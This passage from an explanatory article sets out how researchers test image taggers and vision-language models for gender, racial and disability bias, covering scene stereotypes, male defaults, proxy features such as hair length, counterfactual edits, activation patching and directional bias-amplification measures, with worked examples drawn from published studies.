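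The comparison with the plain portraits is weaker. For all five services, the portrait totals are identical to those that Kyriakou and colleagues collected in October 2018, so the services may have changed before the team tagged the new pictures. Not every setting followed the stereotype, either. Clarifai tagged 250 people as women in the sports bar, nearly twice as many as in the plain portraits, although the online workers had rated the bar as masculine. Because the team used only one picture per setting, it is impossible to know whether bars in general have this effect or whether something about that picture caused it.

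#### Accuracy against fairness

Barlas and colleagues conclude that accuracy and fairness conflict. Clarifai was among the best at recognising gender, but its output most resembled human stereotyping. All four feminine backgrounds improved its F1 score for women. A provider would then have to choose between a tagger that uses stereotypes to recognise gender and one that avoids stereotypes but recognises gender less well.

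In the researchers' own pictures, however, the stereotype brought little overall gain in accuracy. By the counts above, Clarifai tagged about 417 of the 597 people correctly in the plain portraits and 413 in the dress shop. It tagged 170 more women correctly in the dress shop, but 174 fewer men. This is expected, because the researchers put every man and woman into every scene, so the scene carried no information about gender.

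Using the scene to guess gender would raise accuracy on everyday pictures. Suppose that 90 of 100 people photographed in dress shops are women. Clarifai would tag about 91 of the 100 correctly at its dress-shop rates, compared with about 48 at its plain-portrait rates. Six of the ten men would go without a correct tag, but this would lower the score by only six points. A provider that measures accuracy on everyday pictures therefore faces a conflict between accuracy and fairness, which mostly disappears on a test set that balances the groups within each scene.

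A provider can compare racial groups as well as men and women. In six of the eight settings, adding a background changed Clarifai's descriptions of Black people more than its descriptions of other groups. This measures changes in the mix of tags, not errors, but it suggests that testers should also check errors by scene for each race.

### When nothing in the picture shows gender

Pictures that annotators would mark "unclear" need a separate test. No gender tag is correct for them, so a tester can only count how often the system applies each one. Marin-Llobet and colleagues report the most detailed results.

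Of their four models, only LLaVA regularly mentioned gender before being told to guess, and it described 80% of the delivery drivers and 57% of the cleaners as male. Once told to guess, the models gave these shares of "male" answers for some of the 15 occupations:

| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
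| Pilot | 7% | 63% | 58% | 88% | 88% |
| Cleaner | 86% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Nurse | 87% | 33% | 35% | 58% | 47% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88% | 88% | 97% | 92% |
| Preschool teacher | 97% | 40% | 47% | 73% | 53% |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 12% | 20% | 40% | 12% |

Makeup artist was the only occupation for which all four models mostly answered "female", and all four answered "male" more often for cleaners than for pilots. When the researchers asked Qwen2-VL to explain its guess about a florist, it wrote that flower shops are typically associated with women and that the job is not specific to a gender, then answered "male".

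A person had removed any generated picture that showed gender, and the models gave similar answers in a small check with real photographs of construction workers and nurses. All four models are small and openly available, so the percentages may not apply to larger commercial systems. The models were also told to guess, which is unlike normal use.

#### What the models encode before they answer

Marin-Llobet and colleagues also looked inside the models. A vision-language model divides a picture into patches and represents each as a list of numbers, which it recalculates in a series of steps called layers. At each layer, the researchers compared the patches with 21 male words, such as "father", and 21 female words, such as "mother". They found the 20 words closest to each patch and calculated:

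patch score = (female words − male words) ÷ 20

A patch close to 15 female words and 5 male words scores +0.5. A picture's score is the average over the 5% of patches with scores furthest from zero.

For firefighters, the score leaned male from the early layers to the last. For nurses and makeup artists, it leaned female throughout, although less strongly near the end. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, it leaned female in the middle layers but dropped sharply in the late ones, and the models' answers, taken together, were mostly "male". The researchers found no occupation where a male leaning turned into a "female" answer.

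They then tested whether the middle layers influence the answer. Removing the gender signal from one middle layer of Qwen2-VL cut the share of nurses it called female from 65% to 30%. Adding a female signal for three occupations raised the share called female from about 22% to 100%, while a random change of the same size had almost no effect. These trials used only 20 or 30 pictures per occupation, but they suggest that the signal helps produce the answer. The late collapse also appeared, more mildly, in a version of Qwen2-VL that had not been trained to follow instructions, so instruction training probably did not cause it.

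A model that tags a florist as "male" may therefore still link florists with women. This matters if a developer uses the model's internal numbers directly, for instance to search for similar pictures. In a preliminary trial, about 70–80% of the reference pictures closest to those of florists and preschool teachers showed women. However, all the reference pictures of women were set indoors, so the setting may have influenced the matches as much as gender did.

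Clothing colour affected the internal scores too. The researchers changed the colour of one garment in pictures of construction workers and nurses. A pink hat roughly halved the construction workers' male score, and pink scrubs more than doubled the nurses' female score compared with blue ones. They measured this effect in one model's internal scores, not in its answers. Even so, testers who compare scenes should keep the clothing the same, because clothing colour may cause what looks like a difference between a garage and a nursery.

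### Separating a male default from a stereotype about the scene

A tagger that labels a snowboarder "man" may have linked snowboards with men, or it may label anyone "man" when the image does not make their gender clear. The second pattern, a male default, also treats women unfairly, but it does not depend on the scene, and adding more pictures of female snowboarders to the training data might not remove it.

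Snowboarding pictures cannot separate the two, because both lead to "man". A tester also needs a scene with the opposite stereotype, with people who are equally hard to see. Suppose three taggers must guess the gender of obscured figures in a garage and a nursery:

| Tagger | "Man" in the garage | "Man" in the nursery | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male default only | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
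| Stereotype only | 80% | 20% | 50% | 60 points |
| Both | 95% | 65% | 80% | 30 points |

The average shows the default, and the difference between the scenes shows the stereotype. The garage result alone would not distinguish the first two taggers.

The four models in Marin-Llobet and colleagues' study resemble the third tagger. For the five occupations where fewer than 30% of workers are women, they answered "male" for 92% to 98% of the pictures on average, depending on the model. For the seven where more than 70% are women, the average was 58% to 77%. So the models have a strong male default, and their share of "male" answers also differs by 20 to 35 points between the two groups of occupations.

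Systems that generate pictures seem to have a different balance between defaulting to men and following stereotypes. In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025), prompts for stereotypically male professions produced men in 93.0% of the pictures, compared with 68.3% for professions without a stereotype and 22.5% for stereotypically female ones. The systems defaulted to men when a profession had no stereotype, but a female stereotype was strong enough to reverse that default.

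If the pictures do show gender, the direction of the errors helps to separate a male default from the influence of the scene. A male default can cause a system to tag women as men in any scene, but not men as women. The setting must therefore have played a part when Clarifai tagged about 72 men as women in the dress shop. Clarifai also tagged about 70 women as men in the plain portraits, which had no setting. A default fits these errors better, although the women's faces or hair could also have caused them. Of the people Imagga gave a gender, it tagged nearly all as men in every setting, which looks like a default with little or no influence from the scene.

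For the snowboarding example, the tester could collect pictures of figure skaters who are as far away and as covered up as the snowboarders. If the tagger also labels about 30% of the female skaters "man", a male default is the more likely explanation. If the rate falls to around 8%, the snowboarding scene is causing the errors, and the tester can edit the snowboard out of the original pictures to see whether the board is the cause.

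## Measuring role tags that follow a group's appearance

To test whether a tagger applies "nurse" to female doctors more often than to male ones, a tester has to know which people in the pictures are women and which are men. A tagger that outputs only jobs does not supply that information.

### Where the group labels come from

Sometimes the people in the pictures supply the labels. For FHIBE, a collection of consenting people's pictures, Xiang and colleagues required everyone to state their ancestral region and let them choose more than one. According to *FHIBE*, an account by the team that built the collection, users may apply this information only to evaluating bias. For politicians and other well-known people, public records can supply the labels.

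More often, annotators assign the labels by looking at the pictures. *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025) audits how vision-language models link people to health professions. Its labels come from FairFace, a collection of 108,501 pictures that annotators sorted by gender, seven racial groups and nine age bands. FACET, which Meta built for testing fairness, records perceived gender, age and skin tone for about 32,000 pictures. It also labels each person with one of 52 occupations, which serves as the correct role tag.

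Perceived labels work better for this test than for a test of group tags. A person who looks like a woman to an annotator probably has the features that a tagger would associate with women, however that person identifies. Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues (2020) similarly argue in *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems* that gender judged by an onlooker is a poor measure of identity but can be a good measure of stereotypes about appearance. A tester still needs self-reported labels to find out whether, for example, trans women receive more wrong tags than other women.

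### Error rates for each group

Two error rates matter for the tag "nurse", and the tester calculates both separately for women and men:

false positive rate = people who are not nurses but receive "nurse" ÷ all people who are not nurses

false negative rate = nurses who do not receive "nurse" ÷ all nurses

A tagger raises the false positive rate for women when it tags a female doctor "nurse", and the false negative rate for men when it leaves that tag off a male nurse. A tagger that relies on long hair will probably make both mistakes, and a tester who checks only images of doctors will miss the errors on male nurses.

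Comparing how often women and men receive the tag, without checking the correct answers, can hide a tagger's errors. Suppose a hospital's photo library shows 300 women, of whom 200 are nurses and 100 are doctors, and 300 men, of whom 50 are nurses and 250 are doctors. A perfect tagger would apply "nurse" to 67% of the women and 17% of the men, because the hospital employs more female nurses. Now suppose another tagger misses 40 of the female nurses and applies "nurse" to 40 of the female doctors. It also tags 67% of the women as nurses, but its false positive rate for women is 40%, because it mislabels 40 of the 100 female doctors.

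A tag like "beautiful" has no correct answer, so researchers can only compare how often it is applied to different groups. For character traits, such as "trustworthy", they sometimes compare a model's judgements with people's first impressions. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* reports that Wolfe and colleagues (2024) did this for 43 versions of CLIP and concluded that models trained on more data reproduce society's biases more faithfully. A close match with human raters is therefore not evidence that a trait tag is fair.

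### A gap that follows hair length

Take a tagger that a tester has run on pictures of 200 female and 200 male doctors, none of whom should receive "nurse". It applies the tag to 50 of the women and 10 of the men. The tester then splits the results by hair length:

| | Long hair | Short hair | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 45 of 140 (32%) | 5 of 60 (8%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |
| Men | 6 of 20 (30%) | 4 of 180 (2%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |
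| Both | 51 of 160 (32%) | 9 of 240 (4%) | 60 of 400 (15%) |

Long-haired men receive the wrong tag almost as often as long-haired women. To estimate how much of the 20-point gap goes with hair, the tester can work out what the men's rate would be if 70% of them had long hair, as the women do:

0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 2.2% = 21.7%

If the men had the women's mix of hair lengths, the gap would shrink to about 3 points. If the women instead had the men's mix, 10% long and 90% short, their rate would fall to 10.7% and the gap would be about 6 points. Hair length is therefore associated with 14 to 17 of the 20 points, depending on which group's hair lengths are changed.

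The tagger still works worse for the women, who receive 50 of the 60 wrong tags because long hair is seven times as common among them as among the men. A tester who compared only people with the same hair length would find differences of 2 and 6 points and might approve the system. Reporting both results makes sense because the overall gap shows who receives the errors, and the comparison by hair length suggests what to repair.

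The split includes only 20 long-haired men, so the true rate for that group could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. The difference between short-haired women and short-haired men is based on only nine errors, so it could be due to chance or to another feature, such as make-up. Long-haired people may also differ from short-haired people in jewellery or clothing, and those differences could be changing the tag instead. The table also doesn't show whether the tagger exaggerates a link between gender and job that was already in its training labels. Measuring that exaggeration, called bias amplification from gender to the predicted job (A→T), requires the training labels too.

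### Identifying the feature

To learn whether hair itself changes the tag, the tester has to change the hair or compare pictures that differ in little besides the hair. Katzman and colleagues describe several methods that researchers have used.

One method is to collect matched pairs of real photographs, such as similarly composed pictures of a male and a female chief executive. If the tags differ across many pairs, something about the people's appearance probably affects the tags. But two people differ in face, hair and clothing at once, so matched pairs rarely show which feature caused the difference.

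Props can help test whether a role tag follows a group's appearance. A photographer can take one picture of a short-haired doctor and another of the same doctor in a long wig, with the same coat, stethoscope and background. If the tag "nurse" appears only with the wig, the hair is the likely cause. Because a wig may look odd in itself, a third picture in a short wig can help separate that effect from the effect of hair length. The method needs willing volunteers, so samples tend to be small.

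Image generators can produce counterfactual images in much larger numbers, but they may change more than they should. A generator asked to lengthen a man's hair may also soften his jaw or add make-up, since these features tend to occur together in its training pictures. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2023) found that gender cues can also extend well beyond the person. A tester can guard against unintended changes by inspecting the edited pictures and making a control edit, such as changing the hair's colour but not its length.

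Suppose the tester lengthens the hair of the 180 short-haired male doctors in the example. The edit adds "nurse" to 47 pictures and removes it from 2, so the number of pictures wrongly tagged rises from 4 (2%) to 49 (27%). That is close to the 30% for the men who already had long hair, which suggests that hair accounts for most of the difference between long-haired and short-haired men. If the control edit also added the tag to 20 pictures, much of the apparent effect would come from the editing.

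A feature can change the tags without reflecting a stereotype. Katzman and colleagues give the example of a system that performs worse for some groups. If the gap shrinks once researchers remove pictures of partly hidden faces, the obstruction is probably the cause. Testers should also alter features that ought to affect the tags. If removing a doctor's stethoscope changes the tag less often than lengthening the doctor's hair does, the tagger is relying on the wrong evidence.

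#### Looking inside the tagger

The maps that exposed the doctor-and-nurse classifier's use of faces are called saliency maps. Testers can look at them one by one or measure how much of the highlighted area falls on the thing the tag names. For "nurse", they could compare the share on the uniform with the share on the head. A map shows where the evidence lies but not what it is, so a highlighted head could mean that the classifier used hair, make-up or a surgical cap. Maps are most useful for deciding which features to edit.

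Testers can also check whether a tagger's image features contain information about gender, for example by training a small program to predict gender from them. Katzman and colleagues write that, in a system with no group tags, such information suggests the system is using group membership inappropriately. The presence of this information is weak evidence on its own, because a network can contain information that never affects its tags.

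A more direct check, which Marin-Llobet and colleagues also used, is to change the network's activations (the numbers it computes at each layer) and see whether the answer changes. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, with eight models and pictures from FACET and COCO. They asked each model whether a photo showed, for example, a female nurse, then repeated the question with the wrong gender. While the model processed the wrong-gender question, they blended in one layer's activations from the right-gender question and measured how far this moved the answer.

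In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the last language layer accounted for 65% of the effect of swapping the gender word in the FACET test, compared with about 35% for each of the vision layers listed. In InstructBLIP-7B, the vision layers had almost no effect when the question named an occupation but had the largest effect when it did not. Zhao and colleagues also estimated that these layers carry almost none of the gender word's effect in normal operation, with nothing replaced. They conclude that a model can represent gender without using it.

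The researchers then weakened six layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, one at a time, to test whether the most sensitive layers are good places to make repairs. Sensitivity was a poor guide, with a correlation of only 0.33. Weakening the second most sensitive layer moved their bias score by 0.003, while weakening any of three vision layers moved it by at least 0.16. Even the larger changes may not be improvements, because a model with damaged vision may answer "no" more often.

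The experiment changed a word in the question but kept the same picture, so it cannot show whether long hair leads to "nurse". A tester could adapt it by taking the model's activations from the picture with the wig and inserting them while the model processes the picture without the wig. This would show which layers carry the effect of the hair.

### The objection that a group cannot be varied alone

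The tests above try to change one thing and keep the rest fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that nobody can do this with a social group. In their view, the interests, careers and treatment associated with each sex partly make up sex as a social category and are not just effects of a bodily trait, so changing them changes what it is to be a woman or a man.

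Their main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but women applied more often to competitive departments, and the gap disappeared within departments. A common analysis treats sex as a cause of both department choice and admission, and holds the department fixed to isolate the "direct" effect of sex. This assumes modularity, meaning that one causal link can change while all the others stay the same.

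Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject that assumption for sex. They call mathematics a "male-y thing" and argue that this is part of what being a man or a woman means in our society. If women and men applied to mathematics equally often, the categories of man and woman would be different, so the effect of sex in that imagined world would not tell us whether Berkeley discriminated in the real one. They compare this with Catholicism. An individual Catholic can reject the pope's infallibility, but if the whole church dropped the doctrine, being Catholic would mean something different.

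They also imagine an admissions officer who dislikes attached earlobes and rejects applicants who have them. This would be arbitrary, but it would not be discrimination in the usual sense, because nothing else in society depends on earlobes. Sex discrimination is a distinctive wrong because so much else in society depends on sex, and the causal model separates sex from those things. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, had already objected to treating race as something an analyst can vary while the person stays otherwise identical.

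Both arguments are relevant to the hair example, though neither concerns image taggers. If long hair is part of what marks someone as a woman, a tagger that responds to long hair is already responding to gender, and the full 20-point gap is an effect of gender. A developer might instead call only the 3 to 6 points left after adjusting for hair the true effect.

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, defends experiments of this kind. In one study he cites, researchers sent employers similar résumés with stereotypically Black or white names, and the names affected the number of callbacks. Because the researchers changed a signal of race, they did not need to imagine the same applicant living a whole life as a member of another race. Weinberger accepts that deciding what counts as a signal of race involves sociological and moral judgement,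 but he argues that the test works even if race is socially constructed.

Weinberger also discusses two other replies. Greiner and Rubin propose varying the decision-maker's perception of race, while Sen and Wasow propose treating race as a bundle of components and varying those. Weinberger thinks both make simple experiments harder to understand than they need to be. Sen and Wasow's proposal is close to what a wig test does, but Greiner and Rubin's is awkward to apply to a tagger, because a system without group tags may form no judgement of gender that a tester could vary.

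The objection does not rule out the wig test, because Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that someone can change a feature of one individual, and a tagger receives only the picture. Their argument is a reason not to subtract the effect of hair and call the rest the effect of gender. In the example, a tester could instead report that lengthening a male doctor's hair raises the risk of the tag "nurse" by 25 percentage points, that 70% of the female doctors have long hair, and that the women receive five times as many wrong tags as the men.

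### Correct tags for US politicians

Schwemmer and colleagues found the correct but skewed tags mentioned earlier, professions for men and appearance for women. They ran Google's commercial tagger on official portraits of members of the US Congress, who all had the same job and wore business clothes. They also collected 198,170 pictures the politicians had posted on Twitter. For 9,250 of these, at least three online workers checked the tags on each picture. The workers mostly agreed with the tags Google had applied and rejected tags chosen at random, so false positives were uncommon.

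The portraits nevertheless received very different kinds of tags. After adjusting for race, age and party, the researchers estimated these averages:

| Tags per portrait | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical traits and body | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| Occupation | 3.0 | 4.7 |

"Television presenter" was the only occupation that Google applied more often to women. Men were more likely to receive "spokesperson", "military officer" or "white collar worker".

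To rule out a real difference in the pictures, the researchers counted whose hair was visible. Women were only about 1.1 times as likely as men to have visible hair, but Google applied "hairstyle" to more than half the women and to very few men. The researchers call a tagger biased in content if it applies a tag at different rates to different groups when the pictures show the same thing. This bias is mainly a difference in false negatives, since the tagger leaves out true tags more often for one group than for the other.

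Schwemmer and colleagues counted 91% of the women and 86% of the men as smiling. Google applied the tag "smile" to more than 90% of the women but fewer than 25% of the men, so it must have missed at least 70% of the smiling men. The researchers advise against relying on this tag, because they often could not decide whether an expression was a smile. That uncertainty makes the false negative rate less reliable, since the rate depends on knowing which tags should have appeared.

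A simple count of tags can mislead. Google applied "girl" to about 5% of the pictures that congresswomen posted on Twitter and 1.5% of those that congressmen posted. It had also applied "girl" to official portraits of congresswomen, so the difference may partly reflect pictures of the politicians themselves rather than of children.

Two other services had similar problems. Amazon tagged men as "attorney" and "executive" and women as "teen" and "kid", although everyone pictured was at least 34. Microsoft's tags for portraits of women included false positives such as "kitchen" and "cake". These results are several years old, and the companies have since changed their systems, but the method still works for any tagger that returns a short selection from many possible true tags.

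### Occupations guessed from a face

*How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models* tested five openly available models on 420 cropped faces from FairFace, requiring them to pick an occupation and explain the choice. There were 30 faces for each of 14 combinations of race and gender, and the 32 permitted labels included "homemaker" and "criminal". FairFace does not record people's jobs, so the researchers could not calculate error rates and instead compared how often each group received each label. Because the groups were the same size, this comparison was easier to interpret than it would be in an ordinary photo library.

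The models chose "homemaker" and "social worker" more often for women, and "business owner" and "criminal" more often for men. Indian women received "homemaker" or "social worker" more often than women of any other race. Analyzing race and gender together revealed this pattern, which an average over all women would have hidden.

The researchers ran the test with and without asking the models for reasons. Asking reduced the highest counts for "homemaker" and "business owner" but raised the highest count for "social worker", and the overall skew remained. The count for "criminal" fell from 8 to 5, which is too small a change to show that reasoning helps. When limited to one label, the models often gave nearly everyone the same occupation, so the researchers also asked for each model's top three.

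The stated reasons were a poor guide to which features mattered. One Qwen model's explanations cited a smile for both a man it labelled "engineer" and a woman it labelled "homemaker", so something they left out, possibly the person's apparent gender, must also have contributed. Two models' explanations mentioned a turban, but one model chose "criminal" and the other "homemaker". A tester can check such an explanation by editing the feature it names out of the image. If the model still chooses "homemaker" when the woman is no longer smiling, the smile was not necessary for the label.

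### Results on FACET and FHIBE

FACET's occupation labels allow a stricter comparison. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) used 25,416 FACET pictures to test how CLIP assigns people to 42 occupations. CLIP's labels differed significantly between genders in 19 of the occupations and between age groups in 7. The researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Without that correction, chance alone would be expected to produce about two significant results.

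These figures show how widespread the differences are but not which features cause them. The researchers then switched off individual attention heads, small components of the part of CLIP that processes images. This comes closer to testing the proxy route than swapping a word in the question does, because it changes how the model processes the picture.

Results on FACET also depend on which occupations the researchers keep. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) excluded every occupation with fewer than 1,000 pictures, which left 18 of the 52. Large samples make the error rates more reliable, but a model that passes this test could still make stereotyped errors in the other 34 occupations. A developer who needs one of those tags will have to collect more pictures to test it reliably.

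FHIBE's self-reported labels also let researchers test for worse stereotypes than a wrong job. According to Engadget's *Sony has a new benchmark for ethical AI* (2025), some models described people in its pictures as sex workers, drug dealers or thieves, at rates that differed by pronoun and ancestry. When the researchers asked what crime a person had committed, some models gave toxic answers more often for people of African or Asian ancestry, people with darker skin and people who use "he". The question presupposes a crime, so the answers may exaggerate what happens in ordinary tagging. The differences between groups still matter because every picture came with the same false premise.

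FHIBE's builders also found that models tended to work better for younger people and people with lighter skin, though this varied by model and task. They recommend testing combinations of pronoun, age, ancestry and skin tone. Each added characteristic leaves fewer people in each group, which makes the results more detailed but less certain.

### Labels for people with Down syndrome

Most of these tests cover gender, race and age, but a tagger can respond to the appearance of any group. *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (Rondina, Vinci and colleagues, 2025) tested Clarifai and Amazon on pictures of 200 people with Down syndrome and 200 without it, with each group half men and half women. The team prepared the work for a 2023 conference, so the results describe older versions of both services.

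Clarifai applied 316 labels about looks to the 200 women and 135 to the 200 men, or about 1.6 per woman and 0.7 per man. It applied labels about education more often to men. Both patterns appeared among people with and without Down syndrome. Clarifai returned exactly 20 labels for each picture, so every extra label about a woman's looks took the place of another label. But the pictures came from the web, and the women may have differed from the men in make-up, clothing or pose. The earlier audit by Kyriakou and colleagues, in which everyone wore the same grey T-shirt, gives stronger evidence that appearance tags depend on the person.

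Both services applied "child" more often to people with Down syndrome, although the two groups contained similar numbers of children. Their separate age estimates showed the same tendency. The people with Down syndrome were younger on average, so the fairest comparison is between people of similar age:

| People in their twenties | Clarifai: estimated age under 20 | Amazon: estimated age under 20 |
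|---|---|---|
| With Down syndrome | 17 of 51 (33%) | 15 of 51 (29%) |
| Without Down syndrome | 2 of 25 (8%) | 3 of 25 (12%) |

Clarifai also gave an age range below 20 to 5 of the 37 people with Down syndrome who were 30 or older, but to none of the 135 people of that age in the comparison group. Tagging disabled adults as children repeats an old stereotype about them.

"Child" names an age group, so a developer might test it only as a tag that names a social group. In these pictures, though, the errors followed the appearance of people with Down syndrome, a group the tag does not name. A tag that names one group can therefore also need a test for whether it follows another group's appearance, and that test requires labels that most collections lack. Rondina and colleagues had to assemble their own pictures from web searches and stock-photo sites because earlier collections of people with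 Down syndrome showed only children.

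## Telling the two directions apart in one data set

If a collection of pictures has reliable labels for both gender and activities, a developer can use it to test both group tags and role tags, without gathering separate sets of pictures of snowboarders and doctors. Researchers usually do this by measuring bias amplification.

### What the predictions alone can show

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, proposed the first such measure. They worked with imSitu, a collection of pictures of people performing activities, and with 66 kinds of object from COCO. For each activity or object, they calculated each gender's share of the pictures, for example:

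women's share of cooking = pictures of women cooking ÷ pictures of women or men cooking

In the training pictures, this share was 0.66. The researchers then trained a model to predict both the activity and the person's gender, and ran it on new pictures. In the model's output, the share rose to 0.84. For "serving", men's share fell from 0.40 to 0.12. The imbalance grew by an average of 0.050 across imSitu's activities and 0.036 across COCO's objects, and it grew more where the training data was more lopsided.

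The method needs no labels for the new pictures, provided that they resemble the training pictures. But without those labels, nobody can tell which of the two predictions went wrong. Take a small data set that Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, use as an illustration:

| | Painting | Not painting |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 30 | 10 |
| Men | 10 | 30 |

Suppose a data set shows 40 people painting, 30 of them women, so women's share of the painters is 0.75. One tagger gets every gender right but applies "painting" to 36 women, along with the 10 men who really are painting. Another recognises every painter but tags one of the men "woman". Women's share rises to about 0.78 in both cases, 36 out of 46 with the first tagger and 31 out of 40 with the second, even though the first has a faulty role tag and the second a faulty group tag.

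### The directional measure

Wang and Russakovsky separate the two by using the correct label on one side of the link and the prediction on the other. To measure A→T, they sort the test pictures by the person's labelled gender and check the activity tags. To measure T→A, they sort the pictures by the labelled activity and check the gender tags. Both directions use the same formula:

score = 1 ÷ (|A| × |T|) × Σ [ y × Δ + (1 − y) × (−Δ) ]

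The symbols have these meanings:

- A is the list of groups and |A| is the number of groups. T is the list of tasks, meaning the activities or objects that the tagger names, and |T| is the number of tasks.
- Σ adds up the expression in brackets for every pair of a group a and a task t.
- P(t | a) is the share of pictures of group a that show task t, and P(a | t) is the share of pictures of task t that show group a. A hat, as in t̂ or â, marks the tagger's prediction.
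- y is 1 if the group and the task appear together in the training data more often than chance would predict, so that P(a, t) > P(a) × P(t). Otherwise, y is 0.
- Δ is the change that the tagger makes. For A→T, Δ = P(t̂ | a) − P(t | a). For T→A, Δ = P(â | t) − P(a | t).

The second half of the bracket reverses the sign for pairs that are rarer than chance. A positive score therefore means the tagger has, on average, strengthened the existing pattern, and a negative score means it has weakened it.

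In the painting data, women and painting appear together in 30 of 80 pictures, or 0.375. This is higher than the 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 expected by chance, so y is 1 for women. For men, the figure is 10 of 80, or 0.125, which is lower than chance, so y is 0. The first tagger applies "painting" to 36 of the 40 women, but the correct number is 30, so Δ is 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15. For men, Δ is 0. With two groups and one task, A→T is (0.15 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.075. T→A is 0 because the tagger predicted every gender correctly.

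For the second tagger, A→T is 0. Among the 40 painters, the share tagged "woman" rises by 0.025 and the share tagged "man" falls by 0.025. Reversing the sign for men and averaging gives a T→A score of (0.025 + 0.025) ÷ 2 = 0.025.

| | 2017 measure | A→T | T→A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds "painting" to six women | 0.033 | 0.075 | 0 |
| Tags one male painter "woman" | 0.025 | 0 | 0.025 |

The new formula also corrects two other faults in the 2017 measure. That measure treats an object as linked to men if men appear in more than half of its pictures, even when the whole collection has more men than women. COCO has about 2.5 times as many men as women, and men appeared in 56% of its oven pictures, so the measure counted ovens as a male object. When the model then predicted too few men with ovens, the measure gave a negative score, as if the bias had shrunk, although the model had strengthened a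 link between ovens and women.

The 2017 measure's other fault is that it could give equally biased errors very different scores. Suppose 40 of 50 women and 10 of 50 men are cooking. A tagger that misses all ten male cooks scores 0.2, while one that wrongly tags the ten other women as cooking scores 0.033. The directional formula gives both an A→T score of 0.1.

Comparing accuracy between groups would not show the direction of such errors. If the painting tagger missed six female painters instead of wrongly tagging six other women, its accuracy for women would still be 85%, but its A→T score would be −0.075.

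Wang and Russakovsky warn against comparing an A→T score with a T→A score to decide which problem is bigger, because the two often have very different scales. Few pictures of men contain any particular object, so even a large relative change in how often a tagger finds it may alter A→T by only a fraction of a percentage point.

### The keyboard pictures

Keyboards were among the objects whose link to men grew most in the 2017 study. Men's share of the keyboard pictures was 0.70 according to the labels and 0.83 according to the predictions. Wang and Russakovsky reanalysed the same model's output in both directions:

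| | Correct labels | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures of men that show a keyboard | 0.0032 | 0.0020 |
| Keyboard pictures that show a man | 0.70 | 0.78 |

The model missed more than a third of the keyboards in pictures of men rather than adding keyboards that weren't there, and it applied "man" too often when a keyboard was present. Wang and Russakovsky conclude that the fault appears to lie in the gender predictor, not the object detector. Retraining the model to recognise keyboards would have targeted the wrong part.

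The evidence is incomplete because the first row covers only men. If the model missed an even larger share of the keyboards in pictures of women, that would also have raised men's share of the predicted keyboards.

The model may over-predict men at keyboards partly because it over-predicts men in general. Men made up 71.2% of the people in the collection, but the model applied "man" to 75.6%, and adjusting its threshold for "man" removed nearly all the amplification on the 2017 measure. A general default to "man" could account for about 4 of the 8 points by which the model over-predicted men at keyboards. T→A shows that the error is in the gender tag, but a tester still needs both scenes stereotyped as male and scenes stereotyped as female to separate a male default from a learned association between men and keyboards.

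### Hiding the people

To check that the two scores respond to different causes, Wang and Russakovsky trained a model on COCO under three conditions. They left the people visible, covered them with visual noise or covered them completely. With less of the person to go on, a model should have less chance to let gender influence the object tags and more reason to guess gender from the objects. They trained it five times in each condition and averaged the scores:

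| People in the pictures | 2017 measure | A→T | T→A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.027 |
| Covered with noise | 0.014 | −0.004 | 0.043 |
| Covered completely | 0.019 | −0.005 | 0.049 |

The directional scores changed as expected. The 2017 measure rose throughout, so a developer who relied on it would have concluded that hiding people makes bias worse. The difference between noise and complete covering was too small to distinguish from variation between training runs.

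The averages hide large differences between objects. Covering people completely raised the T→A score for keyboards from about 2 to 31 percentage points. For spoons, which appear more often with women, it fell from −3 to −15. A model that defaults to "man" when it cannot see the person would weaken the link between spoons and women. But this default cannot explain the result for ovens, which also appear more often with women in COCO, because their score rose from 8 to 13.

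A→T was close to zero even with the people visible. One reason may be that people are often small in COCO's pictures. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2023), in *Men Also Do Laundry*, measured A→T separately for people who appear at different sizes and found a correlation of 0.89 between a person's size in the picture and the amount of amplification. A low score on street scenes is therefore weak evidence that a tagger will also score low on portraits.

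Scores also vary between training runs. Wang and Russakovsky trained three kinds of network five times each to predict whether a face was young or had a big nose. The networks' accuracy ranking was consistent, but the ranges of their A→T scores overlapped too much to tell which was fairest. A developer who compares two versions of a tagger should train each one several times, or at least resample the test pictures to estimate the uncertainty.

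### Extending the measure to captions

Counting labels works less well for captions, because "He has a ball" and "He does not have a ball" mention the same gender and object. *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning* (2022) introduced a measure called LIC, which tests how well a program can predict a person's gender from a caption with the gender words hidden. If the program predicts gender better from a model's captions than from human ones, the model has amplified bias, but LIC does not separate the two directions.

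Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025), in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, turned this idea into a directional measure, DBAC. Their title describes the two possibilities. A captioner may mention a knife because it has seen a woman, or a woman because it has seen a knife. They measure the first, A→T, as follows:

1. Collect a human caption and a model's caption for each picture, and replace the gender words with a placeholder. "A man with a guitar" loses the word "man".
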